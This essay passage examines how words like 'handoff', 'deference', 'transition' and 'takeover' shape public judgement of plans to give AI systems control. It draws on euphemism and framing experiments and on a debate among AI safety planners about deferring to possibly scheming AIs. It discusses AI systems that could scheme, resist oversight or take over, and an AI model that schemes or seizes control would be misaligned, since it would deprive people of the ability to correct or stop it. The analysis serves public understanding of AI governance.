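They also observe that deferring to AI systems sounds scarier than training more powerful ones, especially to people who don't know how capable the systems already are. This complicates the charge of euphemism, since "handoff" at least implies that something is being transferred. A company that wanted to keep the public calm would probably avoid both "deference" and "handoff" and announce that it was training a better model.

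"Transition" is harder to judge because its meaning is so broad. *AI 2040*, which includes a treaty, and *AI 2027*, which includes a takeover, both describe a transition. The word can therefore hide a danger, but someone who uses it isn't necessarily proposing anything dangerous.

### What the words ordinarily suggest

In ordinary use, a handoff may be temporary or permanent. Doctors and pilots make handoffs routinely, and a pilot can take back the controls in seconds. But Britain had no expectation of getting Hong Kong back after the "handover" to China in 1997, and someone who has sold a house hands over the keys for good. The word does suggest an orderly event, with a willing giver and a recipient who is ready. That is misleading if companies drift into dependence on their AI systems without deciding to, as the *AI 2040* roadmap expects.

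The charge of euphemism fits "deference" better, because people who defer can normally stop. For forty years, American courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice by telling judges to use their own judgement, and the agencies had no say. Under full deference to AI systems, people would be unable to stop, so the word's ordinary sense is misleading about the most important fact.

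"Transition" sounds routine too. It is used for the weeks between a new American president's election and inauguration, and for a change of career. It suggests that things will settle down afterwards, but not usually that anyone will want to go back.

An adjective can soften a phrase more than the noun does. In November 2023, a contributor to a collection of more than 150 essays from Imagining the Digital Future predicted that by 2040 people might "start to seriously envision a graceful handoff" from a chaotic human-run world to one that AI runs. The contributor used "graceful" as a standard, though the word sounds merely pleasant out of context, and warned that a handoff before about 2080 would not meet it, whether people chose the handoff or it happened by default. *AI 2027* puts its large trust-handoff more than fifty years before that date.

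### Experiments with mild words

Psychologists have tested whether mild wording softens readers' opinions, though mostly on subjects other than AI. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with a total of 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about what somebody had done, worded with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, and gave their opinion of the action. For example, Emily worked at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*).

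Participants judged actions more favourably when the statement used the agreeable term instead of the disagreeable one. They rated both kinds of statement as largely truthful, and speakers who used either kind as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. A speaker can therefore improve people's opinion of an act by renaming it, without seeming dishonest.

Walker (2023) reports in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* that the choice of word mattered less for participants in the fourth study who also received factual details about the event, but still had some effect. This is worrying for words about AI, because most readers have very few details. They know less about a large handoff to AI systems, which nobody has ever seen, than about what happens in a slaughterhouse.

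However, the participants knew nothing about who was speaking. Walker considers this a limitation, because people normally take a speaker's interests into account. A reader who sees "safely" and "transition" in an AI company's mission statement may discount the wording because the company sells AI.

Mild words have similar effects in business settings. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* reports experiments with 3,081 participants in total, who considered bribery and fraud less serious when they had euphemistic names and were less inclined to want the offenders punished. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports an experiment with six scenarios about companies, in which euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable but also made ethical practices look better. Mild wording seems to improve people's opinion of almost anything, so planners'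 use of a mild word is not evidence that their plan is bad.

### Leaving out who did it

"Transition" is mild partly because it lets a writer leave out who acts. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, measured the effect of a similar omission. They gave each of 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of the same restaurant fire, written in nearly the same words. In one, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited.

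Students who read that Mrs Smith had toppled the candle rated her blame at an average of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other students rated it at 4.0. The first group also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 in the other group.

In a second study, 179 students learned how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs Smith before they decided what she should pay. The average penalty still differed with the wording, at $731 and $578. The wording therefore affected the penalty directly, not only by changing how much the students blamed her.

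Fausey and Boroditsky's third study used an event that most people already knew about. During the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. Some of the 589 participants read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore". On average, the first group assigned him 39% of the blame and the second group 30%. The first group also wanted to fine him about $89,000, compared with $58,000 for the second. Many participants also watched a video of the incident, but the wording still affected their judgments.

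Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two studies in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* and got the same results with English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the effect on blame was smaller and there was no effect on the penalty. The finding is fairly well supported in English, but may not hold in every language.

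"The candle toppled" has the same grammar as "the world transitioned". If the effect carries over, people who had learned to think of an AI disaster as a transition that went wrong would blame AI companies less for it. But the students were judging an accident that had already happened, whereas people who read a company's plans have to decide whether to let the company go ahead. Nobody has shown that leaving out the actor makes readers more willing to allow it.

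### A one-word effect that nearly disappeared

"Handoff" is also a metaphor, since control can't literally be handed over. Research on metaphors suggests caution about how much a single word can influence people's thinking.

In a set of experiments, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read that crime was "a beast" ravaging the city, and others that it was "a virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to favour law enforcement over social reform.

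Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. They added a neutral version in which crime was "a problem", and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four. Reading about crime did shift preferences toward enforcement, whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one.

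Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. In 2011 people rated these programmes 59 out of 100 on average, meaning they saw them as mostly a form of enforcement. By 2014 the average was 37, closer to social reform. Steen and colleagues had counted the programmes as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, they found the expected effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. They found the opposite effect when they combined that experiment with their own new data and kept the old classification.

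They then ran an experiment without the disputed policy, in which 521 people chose between more police patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who had read about a beast and 53% of those who had read about a virus. Political party mattered far more, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols. FORRT's replication database entry, *Metaphors We Think With*, also lists a successful 2016 German replication of the original research.

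The metaphor probably has a small effect. If "handoff" had an effect of the same size, it would change the answer of about one reader in thirteen. That could decide a close referendum, but most readers' opinions would depend on other things. The dispute also shows how easily researchers can miss or reverse an effect this small, since the result depended on how they classified one answer.

### Experiments on wording about AI

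No published experiment seems to test "handoff", "deference" or "transition" as words for giving power to AI systems. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tests language that attributes human qualities to machines. The researchers asked people in the United States for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it, and analysed 815 responses. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the texts were about language models like ChatGPT, and the rest about systems that recommend films or products.

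The questions included whether humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the answers for the two kinds of AI, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

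Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply, and they became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Even these articles had no clear effect on their views about losing control. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style, but they acknowledge that anthropomorphic language could have an effect over months or years of exposure.

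This is some evidence against the idea that a few mild words can shape public opinion about AI. But the participants had pages of information, whereas Walker and colleagues gave people a single sentence and found that wording did matter. A word may have the most influence where there is little else to read, as in a mission statement or a headline. That explanation is uncertain, though, because in Fausey and Boroditsky's third study the wording affected even people who had watched the video.

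People react when they are told what they would be giving up. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which participants rated their sense of losing control from 1 to 7. The average was 4.14 when humans managed a government service. It was 5.43 when the description emphasized either the government's dependence on AI or the difficulty of assessing the AI's work, and 5.36 when it emphasized that people would struggle to contest decisions. Even AI that did only routine tasks and brought clear benefits left participants feeling less in control.

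To judge a handoff, people would need to know about dependence, assessment and the ability to contest a decision, and the word "handoff" refers to none of them. The experiment suggests that adding them will alarm readers more, whatever noun the writer uses.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give four groups the same paragraph about an AI company, changing only whether it plans to "hand off" its research to AI systems, "defer" to them, "transition" to AI-led research, or "give up control" of the research. Half of each group would also read that nobody could stop the systems if they turned out to be hostile. Researchers would ask readers whether the company could reverse its decision a year later, rather than whether they approve of the plan, because a reader can approve of a plan and still understand it. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the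 one between the beast and virus metaphors, they would need about 660 people per version. If the extra sentence removed the effect of the wording, planners could keep their terms and add the sentence.

### What the plainer words assume

The most obvious alternatives to "handoff" are more alarming, but each also makes its own assumptions about what happens.

| Term | Do people agree to it? | Do the AI systems seek power? | What is the outcome? |
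|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Usually | Not specified | AI systems hold a position of trust, make decisions, or both |
| Giving up on control | Yes, or they stop trying | Not specified | Nobody is trying to control the systems, which may still be too weak to do harm |
| Takeover | Usually not | Usually | AI systems rule |
| Surrender | Yes, but under pressure | Suggests an opponent | Defeat |
| Disempowerment | Not specified | Not specified | People have less power than before |

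The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is a good test of whether blunter words would fit. It approves whatever Safer-4 proposes, and Safer-4 is loyal and would obey a veto. "Takeover" is wrong because Safer-4 hasn't seized anything. "Surrender" suggests the committee lost a fight, but its members believe they have a very good adviser. They have not exactly given up control either, since they still meet and vote.

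"Disempowerment" comes closest because it describes a result without accusing anyone. But a defender of the committee would say that people who can still veto a treaty have power, while a critic would say that their power is only formal. Calling the arrangement "disempowerment" assumes that the critic is right. The word isn't always a criticism, though, since the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses it for a hoped-for future.

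Alarming words can also describe a friendly outcome. Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, describes a vision he thinks many people in AI share, in which they solve alignment, build a superintelligence, and then "it takes over the world, for our benefit". He calls this "benevolent disempowerment". The words "takes over" make it clear that the superintelligence would be in charge, even though many supporters of the vision would welcome that.

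Borretti mainly criticises a different word, "aligned", which he argues lets people avoid every hard question about life after superintelligence. If someone asks whether humans would be powerless, they can reply that an aligned system would care about human agency, so any system that left people powerless wouldn't be aligned. He compares this to solving politics by finding the right dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on for ever.

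The comparison is unfair to planners such as Greenblatt and Stastny, who spell out what an AI system would have to be like and suggest ways to test for it. It applies better to people who define "aligned" by its good results, because they have assumed what they needed to show. It also suggests that critics of "handoff" may be focusing on the wrong word, since most of the reassurance in "we will hand off to aligned AI systems" comes from "aligned".

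Harsh words also have the practical drawback of being easy to deny. A chief executive asked whether her company plans to "surrender" to AI can honestly say no. She would find it harder to avoid the question of whether her staff could shut the systems down tomorrow if the systems resisted.

The company could therefore describe its plan more plainly, but it would need a sentence, such as "From March, our AI systems will choose our research, and if they turn out to be hostile, we won't be able to stop them." This makes clear who is giving up what and whether they could get it back. It doesn't imply that the systems are hostile or that the company is wrong to trust them, so a supporter of the plan could accept it as accurate.

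### The exchange over "giving up on control"

The planners themselves have argued about this. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt said that handing off trust could be right even if the systems might well be scheming, and he suggested "giving up on control" as another name for it.

Greenblatt and Stastny go further in their post on deference, writing that if time were short enough, it could make sense to defer as a last resort to systems that were *likely* to be scheming.

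Kokotajlo, who had allowed for such emergencies himself, began his reply to the comment with "Hold the line, brother!" and continued, "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs!"

A milder term is not always a sign of approval. Greenblatt offered the more alarming phrase while arguing that giving up control might be justified, and Kokotajlo used his own milder term, "handoff", to warn against it. Their choice of words doesn't show which of them is more willing to take the risk.

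They also disagreed about whether the two phrases mean the same thing. To give up *on* something is to stop trying. Kokotajlo noted that people can do this even with a system too weak to take over. Conversely, a company might try very hard to control a system that could already defeat all its efforts. Greenblatt's comparison works better with Redwood Research's technical meaning of control, that people would be safe even if the system were hostile. People who give up control in that sense have handed off trust in Kokotajlo's sense.

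Kokotajlo's worry about normalising is close to Bandura's. If experts calmly discuss when it would be acceptable to trust a scheming AI system, the idea may come to seem less shocking, and a company in a hurry may find it easier to act on. Greenblatt could answer that people facing two terrible options have to compare them, that refusing to discuss one doesn't make the other any safer, and that discussing an option doesn't have to make it seem desirable, as when surgeons discuss when to amputate.

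Unlike a surgeon, who doesn't usually gain from amputating, an AI company may gain a great deal from deciding that its situation is desperate, and it would be judging that for itself. Kokotajlo's concern is therefore reasonable even if Greenblatt is right about the extreme cases. Changing the vocabulary can't fix this, because the remedy would be to have someone else confirm the emergency.

Kokotajlo's purpose was also the opposite of euphemism. He wanted the term to expose risky plans that people defend by saying that humans will still make the important decisions.

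But a person who coins a word can't control how others use it. Perpetrators in the Balkans used "ethnic cleansing" as a euphemism, but the term became an accusation once journalists and diplomats had described what it involved. The opposite could happen to "trust-handoff", which Kokotajlo means as a warning. A company might use it in a press release because "trust" sounds reassuring.

### Technical and everyday meanings

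*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) offers an account of how this happens. Polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings, is usually harmless, and ordinary language depends on it. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when speakers benefit from a word meaning different things to different audiences and can deny one of the meanings if someone objects.

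One of their examples is "alignment". To the public and politicians, it suggests harmony between AI and human values. In technical work, it often means that a system does well on a narrow substitute for those values, such as a score that stands for people's preferences. A developer can therefore seem to promise ethical behaviour while committing only to the score.

Another example is the title of a much-cited paper, "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". The technique gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but more people will read the title than that caveat.

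LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". They don't discuss "handoff", "deference" or "transition". Their examples include "reasoning" and "agent", which sound more impressive in everyday use than in their technical definitions, so a speaker can avoid criticism by claiming the technical meaning. With "handoff", the technical meaning is the more alarming one, because it includes systems that could take over the world. A company could let the public hear the everyday meaning and, if later accused of hiding the danger, point to the definition in a research paper.

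When Onni complains about slipperiness, the objection is to a different shift, from a strong claim to a weak one. Both shifts are possible because the word covers everything from accepting a line of code to putting AI systems in charge of a country.

LaCroix and colleagues don't require any intention to deceive. It is enough that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions benefit from it. This makes their account more useful, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended. But it also gives their own terms a double meaning, because most people would take "strategic" to mean deliberate, and "glosslighting" sounds like an accusation of abuse. A company accused of glosslighting might reasonably feel that the word sounds harsher than its definition.

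Words can soften an idea without their users intending it, and the researchers show little sign of such an intention. Kokotajlo says he wants to expose risky plans, and Greenblatt and Stastny call full deference scary. Their post, Clymer's post and the *AI 2040* roadmap don't confine their main warnings to footnotes. AI companies have a stronger motive to soften, since they need customers and permission to operate. But that motive doesn't prove intent, and OpenAI's chief scientist used "transition" and then warned that humans could lose control of the future.

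The effect depends more on the reader. Walker and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters less to people who know the details, so it probably has little effect on researchers who have read the definitions, though they can still misunderstand one another. In a separate forum discussion, one participant complained that people often talk about a "full handover" without sounding as if they believe in all the constraints it would have to meet. For example, alignment might need a philosophically competent human to stay involved until very near the end. Planners would then need a good understanding of which tasks they could delegate before that point.

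Another participant replied that if people had controlled AI systems well up to that point, they would have trustworthy systems by the time of the handoff. This assumes the earlier work succeeds. Someone who thinks a handoff happens only after systems have become trustworthy will find the word less alarming than Kokotajlo does, because his definition of a trust-handoff also covers systems that are about to betray everyone. Neither participant was trying to soften anything, but a listener who knew only one of the two meanings would misjudge how dangerous the plan was.

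The public is more exposed, because most people will come across these words in headlines, speeches and mission statements, without definitions or details. If Kokotajlo is right that handoff will become a heated political issue, they are also likely to hear the words from politicians. Some of the eight experiments in Walker's dissertation, which had 4,828 participants in total, tested partisan language. Democrats and Republicans both thought speakers who used their own side's terms were more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally. When each side read descriptions in its own terms, the two sides disagreed more about the events themselves.

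If the same thing happens with AI, one side may talk about a "transition" and the other about a "takeover", and each will reward speakers for using its own word. A speaker who says exactly which decisions a company is giving to which systems, and whether anyone could stop them, may then be less popular with both sides. That would give politicians and companies a reason to avoid being so specific, even if none of them intended to mislead anyone.
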